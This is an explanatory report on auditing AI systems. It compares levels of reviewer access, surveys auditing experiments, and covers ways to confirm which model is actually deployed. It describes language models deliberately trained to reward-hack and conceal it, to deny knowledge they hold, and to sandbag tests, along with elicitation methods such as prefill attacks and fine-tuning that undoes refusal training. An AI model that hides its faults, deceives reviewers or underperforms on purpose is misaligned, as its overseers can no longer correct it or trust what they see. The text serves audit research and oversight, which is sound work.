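Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. One such assumption is that the tests resemble real use, which nobody can fully check before release. Vadlamani and colleagues note that people find new uses for a system once they have it and change their behaviour in response to its outputs. Some of the conditions that trigger a fault may therefore not exist yet when a reviewer tests the model.

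### The 2024 case against black-box access

In January 2024, as far as the public knew, outside reviewers of the leading AI models worked mainly with black-box access. Some companies had argued that this was enough. While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated and compare a black-box audit to judging a piece of software without reading or changing its code.

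A reviewer who can only query a system cannot examine its parts separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it. This matters if someone could steal the model without the filter. The reviewer also learns little about why a failure happened, so the developer may just train the model on the examples that failed, which can leave the underlying problem in place.

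White-box access lets a reviewer search for failures much more efficiently. *Gradients* show how the model's output would change if its input changed slightly, so instead of guessing, a reviewer can follow them towards an input that makes the model fail. This works best for images, because pixels, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts, but researchers have found approximations for text. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were secret, began as white-box attacks on open models.

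White-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tell conservative users one thing and liberal users another. A reviewer limited to queries can only collect cases in which the model treats both alike. A reviewer with access to the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer, can check whether they contain any trace of the user's politics. If there is none, the model has nothing to base different answers on. But the reviewer may miss a trace because the method is too weak, and Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are imperfect.

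Fine-tuning helps reveal abilities that a model has but normally does not show. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but a small amount of further training on harmful examples can undo almost all of that training. A reviewer with fine-tuning access can therefore find out what the model could do if someone removed its restraints.

Outside-the-box access helps in different ways, by letting reviewers inspect the training data and choose what to test. People who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and sexual material, some of it related to child abuse, that others had overlooked. If reviewers know that the people who labelled the training data were unrepresentative, they know which social biases to test for. They can also spend their time on new tests if they know which ones the developer has run.

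A reviewer can do most of this without a copy of the weights. With what Casper and colleagues call *de facto white-box access*, the reviewer runs its own analyses through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In 2024, designing an interface that was flexible and secure enough was still an open problem.

Casper and colleagues' survey of techniques shows that reviewers with more access can do more things, but it does not measure how many more faults they find. Measuring that would require giving reviewers different levels of access to the same faulty model and comparing how many faults they find.

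### Audits of models with known faults

Researchers can score an audit only if they already know what is wrong with the model, so they usually plant the fault themselves. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an *auditing game* with a language model they had given a hidden objective. The model engaged in *reward hacking*, meaning it exploited flaws in how its answers were scored instead of doing what the developer wanted. The researchers had also trained it to conceal this. Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing its objective.

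Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the fault. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, add that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model through its API, as customers do, did not. The API-only team could not search the training data for signs of what the model had learned, look inside the model, or train it further.

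The result fits the argument of Casper and colleagues, but four teams are too few to settle much. The team that failed may just have been less skilled or less lucky. A team with both the weights and the training data also cannot show which made the difference. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was again not enough to identify the faulty models in a later game, which involved models that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities.

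Experiments with AI auditors are easier to repeat, and their results look less favourable to white-box access. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One kind gives hints about a secret word without saying it. Another follows coded instructions hidden in the prompt. The third answers every question as if the user were, for example, a woman, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. A second, smaller language model then had to guess the secret using various tools.

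The best tools in all three settings were unusual queries. In a *prefill attack*, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model finish it. The auditor can also make the model write the user's next message, which may work because the model learned to keep the secret only when speaking as the assistant. White-box tools also helped, but less. One shows which words rank highest in the model's middle layers, before the last layers produce the output. For the third model, these included words related to women even while the model denied knowing the user's gender.

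In a much larger comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 faults in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, including a bias towards Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of inventing references about AI safety. For each fault, some copies learned from example conversations and others from documents that described the fault. The researchers then trained every copy not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which made 56 models in total. An AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. An audit counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

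The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat alone and in 58% with the best additional tool. That tool uses a second AI model to write many different pieces of raw text, which the audited model continues without the usual chat format. Similar tools for writing the user's messages and for prefilling the model's replies reached 53% and 52%, respectively. Without the second AI model, these techniques did no better than chat alone.

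White-box tools raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40% to 47%, but slightly lowered it on the models trained more strongly not to confess. One white-box tool, which shifts the model's activations towards honesty, reduced overall success to 22%, partly because the altered models often confessed to faults they did not have and the agent wasted effort investigating them.

White-box access may still be useful, because much of the trouble was in how the agent used its tools. In one case, the fault was a habit of faking solutions to programming problems. One tool correctly pointed to programming competitions, but the agent then asked generic questions about coding and missed the fault. A skilled person might have found it. Sheshadri and colleagues also think that the choice of set-up may matter less as agents become more capable.

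The best black-box tools also require more access than many customers get. Cywiński and colleagues count having the model complete a half-written user message as black-box access, but describe it as a non-standard function. A developer can limit such functions to reviewers, and the experiments suggest that a reviewer should ask for them early, since they reveal a lot without exposing the model's internals.

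These tools may work mainly by recovering pieces of the training data. Having the model continue raw text worked best on the models trained on documents, where it succeeded in more than 80% of audits. When asked to write the user's messages, one version of the model that favours Anthropic's researchers invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then uncovered the fault in 15 of 16 audits. None of the white-box tools helped with this fault. A reviewer who could search the training data could probably have found the same clue.

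The comparison also shows how much a reviewer's expectations can limit what it finds. One tool gave the agent summaries of automated tests that mostly offered the model opportunities for serious sabotage. With the summaries, the agent detected a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17 with chat alone. But it detected excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60, because it relied on the summaries and explored less on its own.

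The average success rate across tools was 22% on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. In these audits, the agent already knew that the model had a fault. The faults were also narrow additions to a finished model, which may make them easier to find than faults that develop gradually during training. So *d* for a well-hidden fault may be far below the 0.6 assumed earlier, even for a reviewer with good tools.

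### Trading access for data and computing power

A reviewer can run short of data and computing power as well as access. Goyal and colleagues vary all three. *Access* is how much of the model the auditor can see, from its final answer alone, through the numerical scores behind the answer, to more and more of its hidden layers (the steps of computation between input and output). *Data* is the number of queries, and *computing power* is the size of the auditor's own model. The auditor in each experiment is a *probe*, a small neural network that learns the audit task from examples with known answers. Goyal and colleagues trained probes on three tasks with many combinations of the three resources, 64 times for each combination.

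| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the auditor | How differently does the model treat two groups on average? | Did the developer report the model's real response, or its response to another input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models under audit | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each classifier | From 100 up to 3,000 for each language model |
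| Size of probe, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Most useful resource | Data and computing power | Access | Access, but one hidden layer is nearly enough |

For the fairness task, Goyal and colleagues trained classifiers that give a yes-or-no answer based on five inputs, including group membership. The fairness gap is the difference between the two groups' shares of yes answers. More queries reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for the larger probes. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and seeing more of the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

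The gap between groups is a difference in the answers, so an auditor can measure it without knowing the reasons behind them. Measuring it more precisely takes more answers. If yes and no are equally common, an auditor that simply compares averages will typically have a margin of error of about 0.2 either way with 50 questions about each group, and about 0.02 with 5,000.

In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer receives a query, runs the model on a different input and reports that response as the answer to the original query. Goyal and colleagues chose the substitute input to be as close as possible to the original while reversing the answer, so that the false response would look plausible. They measured the probe's success by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing,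 and 1 is perfect.

Probes that saw only the yes-or-no answer scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or how many queries they made. Access to the numerical score behind the answer raised that by 0.08 on average, the hidden layer closest to the output by another 0.06, and the layer closest to the input by 0.05. The layer closest to the input probably helps because it still carries details of the input that later layers have lost. Goyal and colleagues point out that many layers of activations would be much harder for a developer to fake than a single answer, but the probes were not tested against a developer who tried to fake them.

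The lie-detection task used Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B, along with an existing set of replies, each labeled as honest or a lie. The models had been told to deceive in some cases, and a reply counted as a lie only if the model got the same statement right at other times. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less.

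More data partly made up for missing access. Without access to hidden layers, going from 100 to 3,000 labelled replies raised the score by about 0.17, to 0.90. A probe with access to one hidden layer reached 0.92 with only 100 replies, and 0.98 with 3,000. Goyal and colleagues call this an *exchange rate* between resources. They draw curves through combinations that give equally good audits, and use them to find how much of one resource replaces a given amount of another. In this case, access to one hidden layer helped slightly more than a 30-fold increase in data.

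How well more data or queries can replace access varies a lot. On Mistral, enough data could replace access to the hidden layers. In the manipulation task, an auditor that saw only yes-or-no answers had no substitute for greater access. For fairness, extra access helped so little that a developer could refuse it and offer more queries instead without harming the audit much. This gives reviewers and developers room to negotiate, as Goyal and colleagues hope. But a developer could also exploit it by offering unlimited queries to a reviewer whose question no number of queries can answer.

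Charnock and colleagues, by contrast, write that different kinds of access do not appear to be substitutable. For example, they expect a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, to be very hard to find with black-box access, even for a reviewer who has the full training dataset. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because they accept that richer information or deeper access can partly make up for a lack of time. Also, Goyal and colleagues mostly studied quantities that an auditor can estimate more and more accurately, whereas a reviewer either finds a backdoor's trigger or doesn't. For faults of that kind, the 2024 argument still seems right, although Charnock and colleagues rely on earlier research and expert discussions and ran no experiments.

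The exchange rates, as they stand, are a poor guide to the access a real reviewer needs. Two of the three tasks involve tiny classifiers that Goyal and colleagues built from artificial data. The probes also learned from examples with known answers, including more than 1,000 other classifiers in each of these two tasks, and a reviewer of a commercial model would rarely have anything similar. A cleverer auditor might do better with the same resources, so the results are lower bounds on what each combination allows. However, the curves show the best of the 64 runs, so a reviewer who can try only once would probably do worse. The experiments test access only up to activations, not to weights, fine-tuning or training data.

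The probes for lies also did badly on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar kinds to 0.67 on new ones, such as denying knowledge to a user who has announced a harmful purpose. For one new kind, the scores for Llama and Mistral were no better than guessing. More training data often lowered the scores on new kinds, and for that one kind more access did too, probably because the probes learned details of the familiar lies that did not carry over. A reviewer who reports a score of 0.99 may therefore be right about the familiar kinds and have little idea how often the probe misses others. Reviewers who use queries have much the same problem when they don't think of the right conditions to test, and access to activations does not remove it.

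### Information and time

Charnock and colleagues list three things a reviewer needs: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into access levels (AL), mainly for tests of dangerous abilities.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, with the chain of thought, versions without safety training, and filters that the reviewer can switch off | Instructions the developer gives the model, broad description of training data, list of safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
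| AL2 | Also word probabilities, responses of the safety filters and fine-tuning on the reviewer's own data | Also detailed methods of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Also activations, gradients and full control over how fine-tuning works | Also a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Releases that depend on the result of the review |

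Even AL1 gives a reviewer far more access than a customer gets. A reviewer at this level can tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter, which answers one of the 2024 complaints about black-box access. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer AL2 without serious security risks. As of their January 2026 paper, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, so the evidence for its benefits comes from open models.

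Information about a model can change how a reviewer interprets a test result. If a model fails to answer a dangerous question, it may lack the knowledge, or it may be following the developer's standing instructions not to answer. A reviewer who can read those instructions is much better able to tell which. The information a developer provides can also be very limited. In one case mentioned by Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was better than nothing, but a full internal report would have let METR check whether the internal tests were any good.

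The figure of 20 business days comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes it as enough for most evaluations, but outside evaluators often get only days. A computer can send 30,000 queries in a few days, so a short deadline barely limits the testing that the detection formula describes. It does limit the search for new conditions to test. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat tests that went wrong, and tend to find only obvious problems. During a longer review, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version that differs from the one under review.

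Deeper access also takes longer to use. A reviewer who receives activations and thousands of pages of documents on Monday and must report on Friday will probably learn less from them than from a week of well-chosen queries. Reviewers should therefore negotiate time and access together, since extensive access may be of little use if it lasts only a few days.

### Matching access to the question

Some disputes would remain even if the reviewer could see everything. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the argument over COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given risk score meant the same for both groups. Both sides used the same data but different definitions of fairness, and more access to the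 software would not have settled which definition to use. Theoretical work also shows that a reviewer with full access to the model can still miss some faults.

The table gives the least access a reviewer needs to answer each question reasonably well, judging by the arguments and experiments above. It assumes the reviewer has enough time and the developer answers honestly, except where the question is whether the developer is answering honestly.

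| Question | Least access that can answer it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model misbehave in ordinary use, and how often? | Queries | About three tests are needed for every one implied by the fault's frequency, and they must resemble real use |
| Does the model treat two groups differently on average? | Queries, in large numbers | People must first agree on a definition of fairness |
| Does a refusal come from the model or from a filter? | Queries with the filters switched off | The developer must provide this version |
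| Can a determined user get around the safeguards? | Queries for many attacks, gradients for the strongest | Failing to break a safeguard does not prove that it is safe |
| Does the model have dangerous abilities that it normally doesn't show? | Fine-tuning | The reviewer needs suitable training examples and time |
| Did the developer report the model's real response? | Numerical scores, and preferably hidden layers | The developer might fake these too |
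| Is the model lying in a particular reply? | One hidden layer and labelled examples of lies | Detectors may fail on new kinds of lie |
| Does the model have a hidden tendency that nobody suspects? | Queries with prefilling and raw text for some tendencies, training data or white-box access for others | Reviewers miss many planted faults even with good tools |
| Did the developer train the model on illegal or biased material? | Training data | The dataset may be too large to read in full |
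| Did the developer ignore warnings from its own tests? | Internal test reports, documents and staff | Staff may not have written everything down |
| Is the model free of hidden faults? | No known form of access is enough | A reviewer can only make such faults less likely |

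## How can a reviewer tell that the system inspected is the one in use?

A reviewer with deep access and plenty of time can still examine the wrong system. Suppose a reviewer tests in June whether a model will help with cyberattacks, and finds that a filter blocks nearly all such requests. In July the developer loosens the filter because it has also been blocking legitimate security engineers. The findings are still right about the June system, but customers now use a different one. Customers need to know about the *deployed system*, the version in use with its instructions and safeguards, and the reviewer often has only the developer's word for what that is.

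The developer may leave out important records or deploy a different version from the one the reviewer examined. The model may also behave differently under test, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look for *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately performs badly to avoid triggering a safety threshold.

The first two can happen without bad faith. A system can become more dangerous without any change to its weights if the developer gives it a new tool, changes its standing instructions or sends some users' requests to another model. Brundage and colleagues call this *configuration drift*. They also point out that a developer runs many versions at once, including previews for partners, copies fine-tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An accurate review of the flagship can still miss a riskier version. Some missing records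 may never have existed. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that AI developers working on several projects at once often treat documentation as optional.

### Huawei's source code in Britain

Britain worked on this problem for a decade with telecoms equipment. Huawei, a Chinese company, supplied much of the equipment in British networks, and the government wanted to manage the risk to national security. The operators that bought the equipment could not read its source code. Under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury in November 2010 so that a small team could read the code for the operators.

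*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) describes the centre, which belonged to Huawei and had 39 staff at the end of 2019. Permanent staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. Staff reported weaknesses to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the operators and Huawei. An oversight board supervised the work from 2014 and reported to the government every year. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

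But network equipment doesn't run source code. A program called a compiler first turns the code into a *binary*, a file the machine can execute. To confirm that the code they had read was the code in use, the centre's staff had to build the binary themselves and compare it with the one Huawei shipped. The board calls a match *binary equivalence*, which allows the two files to differ as long as someone can explain every difference.

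The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei did not promise the full code until December 2016. When it sent everything again in 2017, every package was larger than before. The table traces the matching problem through the HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report*, *Annual Report 2018*, 2019 and 2020 reports, and *Annual Report 2021*.

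| Report | Does the code match the product? | The board's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | No product matched yet | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" |
| 2018 | The centre can rebuild one product out of four in a trial, but no operator uses that build | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | Operators cannot install that build, and the centre has not finished checking the other three | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | Eight builds match, each as a special project | Limited assurance |
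| 2021 | Huawei supplied eight matching builds during 2020 and promised matches for all official releases of its British network products from that December | Progress on known problems, but no overall improvement in quality |

In 2019, more than eight years after the centre opened, the board still could not be confident that the code the centre's staff had read was the code running in British networks. This was because Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, some of its compilers could produce different output from the same code, and components with the same version number differed significantly. The centre had described many of these problems in 2016, and Huawei had rejected its findings. The NCSC did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects.

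So ordinary disorder was enough to stop a skilled team that had legal backing and, from 2017, apparently all the code. Even an honest AI developer would leave its reviewers in the same position if it could not reconstruct which weights, instructions and filters it used to serve a customer on a given day.

Differences between customers' versions added to the centre's work. In 2019 four British operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one. Huawei claimed that all five came from a global product line, but the board saw no evidence of this, so the centre could not rely on analysis done in other countries.

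The centre's work was still useful. It reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018, and Huawei fixed all the vulnerabilities that the centre reported in 2020. A fault in the code that the staff read was probably in the shipped product too, since the two were closely related. But when the staff found no faults, they could not conclude that the product had none. Doubt about whether a reviewer saw the right version therefore weakens a finding of no faults much more than a finding of faults. As the board noted, even a perfect match would have shown only that the centre had read the right code, not that the code was good.

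In July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products because it feared that new American trade restrictions would prevent it and the centre from giving enough assurance about some products. Huawei had already begun to replace American components, and the centre expected the redesigned hardware to take more effort to check. Operators must remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to IT World Canada. The centre had taken nine years to match eight builds, so it was badly placed to keep up with a redesign, although the matching problem did not directly cause this decision.

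### Fingerprints of the model file

AI models are easier to check than Huawei's software because their weights aren't compiled from source code. The weights are a file, and a reviewer can calculate its *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters that depends on the whole file. Changing one weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The reviewer can publish the hash because it reveals practically nothing about the weights. Anyone with access to the deployed file can later calculate its hash and compare it with the published one.

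If the hashes match, the files are identical. The check takes little computation for a model of any size, and the reviewer can also take hashes of the instructions and filter settings. But someone has to calculate the second hash on the machines that serve customers, and if the developer does this, the reviewer must again rely on the developer's word. Any change to the files also changes the hash, so the check fails when a developer stores the weights less precisely to save memory, just as it does when the developer installs another model.

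### Comparing answers

A reviewer who cannot access the developer's machines can compare the answers customers get with those of the reviewed model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes this problem for companies that sell access to a named model. A provider may advertise the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 but serve the 8-billion-parameter version, intentionally or by mistake. The auditor sends prompts and checks whether the answers could plausibly have come from the advertised model. A good test should rarely flag an honest provider, rarely miss a substitution, and keep working if the provider tries to defeat it.

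The more alike two models are, the more queries it takes to tell them apart, so a slightly altered copy of the reviewed model is harder to detect than a crude replacement. Suppose the reviewed model, when asked for a random number from 1 to 10, gives 7 in 30% of its answers, and another model does so in 20%. A test that falsely indicates a switch one time in 100 and misses a real one one time in 20 needs about 340 queries. If the other model gives 7 in 29% of its answers, the test needs about 37,000. Real tests can combine many kinds of question and may need fewer queries.

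*CertClaim* (2026) describes several recent tests. One, from 2025, compares how the two services continue passages from Wikipedia. Of those published in 2026, one uses random-generation tasks, another uses wrong answers that a model gives repeatedly near the limits of its knowledge, and a third uses which tool an AI agent picks when several would do the same job.

According to *CertClaim*, these tests compare the service with the model in only one set-up, so an honest provider that changes its instructions or sampling settings can appear to have swapped the model. This is a false alarm for a customer who only wants to know which model they are paying for, but it is partly useful to a reviewer, because a change of instructions may also make the review out of date. The reviewer can treat the result as a reason to ask the developer what changed, but not as proof that the model was swapped.

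*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that checks based only on a model's answers or style are often not robust against realistic substitutions. Many alternatives need access that outsiders don't have. The paper's own method relies on summaries of the model's reasoning, which some services show to users. A reviewer with an inspection right could do better by asking for the numerical scores behind each answer. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, such scores helped expose substituted responses that yes-or-no answers did not reveal.

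### Hardware that reports what it ran

Some recent chips can prove what they are running. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, offers a *secure enclave*, a sealed area whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. When the enclave starts, the system takes a hash of the software and weights inside it and signs the hash with a key traceable to the manufacturer, producing a signed statement called an *attestation*. The reviewer checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the hash matches the one recorded during the review.

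With a hash alone, the reviewer relies on the developer to report what is on the machine. With attestation, the hardware reports it, but the reviewer has to trust the manufacturer and assume the chip has no serious flaw. Each attestation covers only one machine, so the reviewer needs one for every machine that serves customers, or one with every reply. The developer needs suitable chips and probably has to rebuild some of its software to use them.

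Experience with this is limited. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has tested its system with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute in H100 enclaves. The aim was to protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests. The trials are some evidence that a reviewer can work inside an enclave, but they used only small AI systems that were not in commercial use, so they don't show that a developer can attest to a leading model while it serves millions of people.

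### Proofs that do not reveal the model

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. Here the statement is that a particular answer came from a particular model. The developer publishes a *commitment* to the weights, which works like a hash and ties the developer to one model. The developer then runs the model on a query and produces the answer along with a proof. The reviewer checks the proof against the query, the answer and the commitment, without seeing the weights.

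To make the proof, the developer rewrites the whole calculation as a huge set of equations that all hold only if every step was correct. The equations are combined so that the reviewer can check a few randomly chosen points instead of every equation. A wrong step would almost certainly show up at those points, and extra random numbers hide the weights.

With this method, the reviewer does not need to trust the developer or the chip. The developer can also prove other statements, for example that the committed model scored at least 90% on an agreed test. The main drawback is that making a proof takes far more computation than producing the answer, and the amount grows with the size of the model. Proving every reply from a leading model is probably impractical.

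Spot checks would reduce the number of proofs needed. The developer would record a commitment to each reply when sending it, and the reviewer would later choose replies at random for the developer to prove came from the inspected model. If another model had written 1% of the replies, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The developer would also have to record the random numbers used to choose the model's words, because otherwise a second run might give a different reply.

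The proof covers only the calculation that the developer committed to. If a separate filter or set of instructions shapes the reply, the commitment has to include it. A valid proof shows which model ran but, like a match between source code and binary, does not show whether it is safe.

### Finding out what is missing

None of these methods can reveal records the developer never handed over or models it never mentioned. Brundage and colleagues propose other safeguards against such omissions, at least for the most demanding reviews.

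One is *compute accounting*, which means checking a company's declared activities against the computing power it has. Suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips, or 9 million chip-days in a 90-day quarter. If its logs of training, testing and customer use cover only 8.5 million, the missing 500,000 would be enough to train a model that needs 400,000. Idle time or broken machines could also explain the gap, so it justifies questions but doesn't prove that a hidden model exists. Brundage and colleagues say that this accounting is technically hard, and that at lower levels of assurance auditors will probably have to trust what companies tell them about computing power.

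A reviewer can also sample logs at random, but this works only if the sample is drawn from a list that the developer cannot edit. For instance, if the developer numbers its incident reports in order, the reviewer can ask for 150 numbers chosen at random. If 2% of the reports are missing, the request has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Another check is to compare the developer's public statements with its private documents.

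Staff may know about a system that appears in no record. Brundage and colleagues want staff to have protected channels for speaking to auditors, and rewards for reporting concealment. They also think that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditing standards already allow.

The British centre tried to build Huawei's product and failed, which is how it discovered that Huawei had sent only part of its code. As a similar further check, a reviewer of an AI system can try to repeat a sample of the developer's own tests from the records it received. If the results differ, the records are incomplete or wrong, and the reviewer doesn't need to know in advance what the problem is.

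### How much a review takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* to distinguish reviews that reach the same favourable conclusion on very different evidence. The levels range from an audit that relies heavily on what the company states to one that should be able to detect deliberate deception by a company with large resources. The costs and dates are their rough estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the top two levels assume that significant investment starts soon.

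| Level | Typical length | What the auditor still takes on trust | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company states | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months | The areas sampled are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
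| 4, very high | Continuous | Nobody has found an entirely new way around the checks, or a flaw in long-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

An auditor at level 1 tests one system, mostly through queries, and reads a limited amount of internal material. The auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2 the auditor also interviews staff across the company, repeats some of its tests, and uses statistical tests to confirm that the model under review is the one in use. Level 3 adds access to the weights of every model and the right to examine any decision. Level 4 adds hardware attestation, unannounced inspections and several independent teams. Brundage and colleagues think this level could eventually support agreements between countries such as the United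 States and China.

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all leading AI systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. This is a modest target, because level 2 can still miss undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud and problems in areas the auditor did not sample. Level 2 may be enough if the main worry is carelessness, but even level 3 may not satisfy people who think a developer has strong reasons to deceive its reviewers.

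The levels also show that a reviewer can have deep access without a matching level of confidence. HCSEC's security-cleared specialists spent years reading source code, which seems to fit level 3 or higher, but for most products they couldn't confirm that they had examined the version in use, as an auditor at level 2 is supposed to do. A review is therefore hard to place on the scale unless the reviewer says which checks it made and which facts it took from the developer. This is why Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its level.

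### When a review goes out of date

Brundage and colleagues say that an accurate review can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models, the surrounding software and the safeguards. An AI system may change before the reviewer has finished writing, whereas a financial auditor can sign off on last year's accounts knowing they will stay the same.

Suppose a developer makes changes that matter at random times, once every 30 days on average. The table shows what share of the time the latest finished review still describes the deployed system. The longer review takes 28 days, which matches the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice.

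| When reviews start | Each review takes 5 days | Each review takes 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 7% | 3% |
| Every 30 days | 54% | 25% |
| After every change | 85% | 39% |

Starting a review after every change takes about as many reviews as starting one every 30 days, but keeps the findings current much more of the time. It works only if the developer tells the reviewer about each change or the reviewer can detect it. Even with a new review after every change, the findings of a 28-day review are out of date most of the time. But shorter reviews find less, so shortening every review isn't a good solution.

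Brundage and colleagues suggest checking different subjects on different schedules. A company's governance and safety culture change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. A new training run, a release or a serious incident should trigger its own review. Automated monitoring should cover the things that change fastest, such as how the public service behaves and how the developer has configured it.

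They would also attach conditions to each finding, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the system. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would lose its status or drop to a lower one until someone reviewed the system again. Similarly, an approved aviation organisation must apply for an amendment if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. AI has no agreed rule for which changes count as material. Such a rule would need to catch small changes that add up to a different system without suspending certificates over trivial updates.

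Continuous monitoring also produces false alarms. A daily statistical test that wrongly flags an honest developer one time in 100 will do so almost four times a year. If each alarm suspended the certificate, developers and customers would soon stop taking suspensions seriously. The reviewer can prevent most false alarms with a modest increase in queries. In the earlier example with random numbers, raising the number of queries from about 340 to about 600 a day reduces the false alarm rate to one in 10,000, or about one every 27 years for an honest developer. Detecting a small change to the model would still take far more queries, so the developer should also have to announce its changes in advance.

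## When can outsiders rely on a report whose evidence they may not see?

Even a reviewer who has recently examined the right system may not be allowed to show others the evidence. Outsiders then have to decide how much to believe a report with gaps, which depends partly on why the gaps are there. Economists have studied this problem since about 1980, mostly for sellers who know more than their buyers, and many of their results also apply to AI developers.

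### Why silence can be a bad sign

Suppose AI systems' safety scores on some agreed scale are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score, can either prove it or say nothing, and wants outsiders to think it is as high as possible. If every developer said nothing, outsiders would assume the average score, 50, so every developer above 50 would gain by publishing. Outsiders would then assume that the developers who stayed silent score 25 on average, and everyone above 25 would publish too. In the next round the assumed score drops to 12.5, and this continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has no reason to publish.

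Economists call this *unravelling*. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, both showed that if buyers treat missing evidence as a bad sign, all but the worst sellers disclose what they know. Nobody would need a law to make them do it. But the argument rests on strong assumptions:

- Developers have the evidence, and outsiders know that they have it.
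- Developers can withhold evidence but cannot fake it.
- Publishing costs nothing.
- All outsiders agree on which results are good, so a developer always knows what it would like them to believe.
- Outsiders notice when evidence is missing and assume the worst.

A developer can't easily invent evidence that a reviewer has examined. The other assumptions are less likely to hold. Outsiders often don't know which tests a developer has run, so they can't notice that a result is missing. Outsiders also have different interests, so news that a company's research is speeding up may please its investors but alarm a regulator.

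Publishing can also hurt a developer, for example when competitors learn from what it publishes. If the harm is equivalent to losing 10 points, the developer publishes only if its score minus 10 is higher than the score outsiders assume for silent developers. If everyone below *t* stays silent, their average score is *t*/2. The cut-off is where *t* − 10 = *t*/2, so *t* is 20. A fifth of developers then stay silent, and their average score is 10, so an outsider who assumes the worst about them is too harsh.

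### Evidence that has to stay secret

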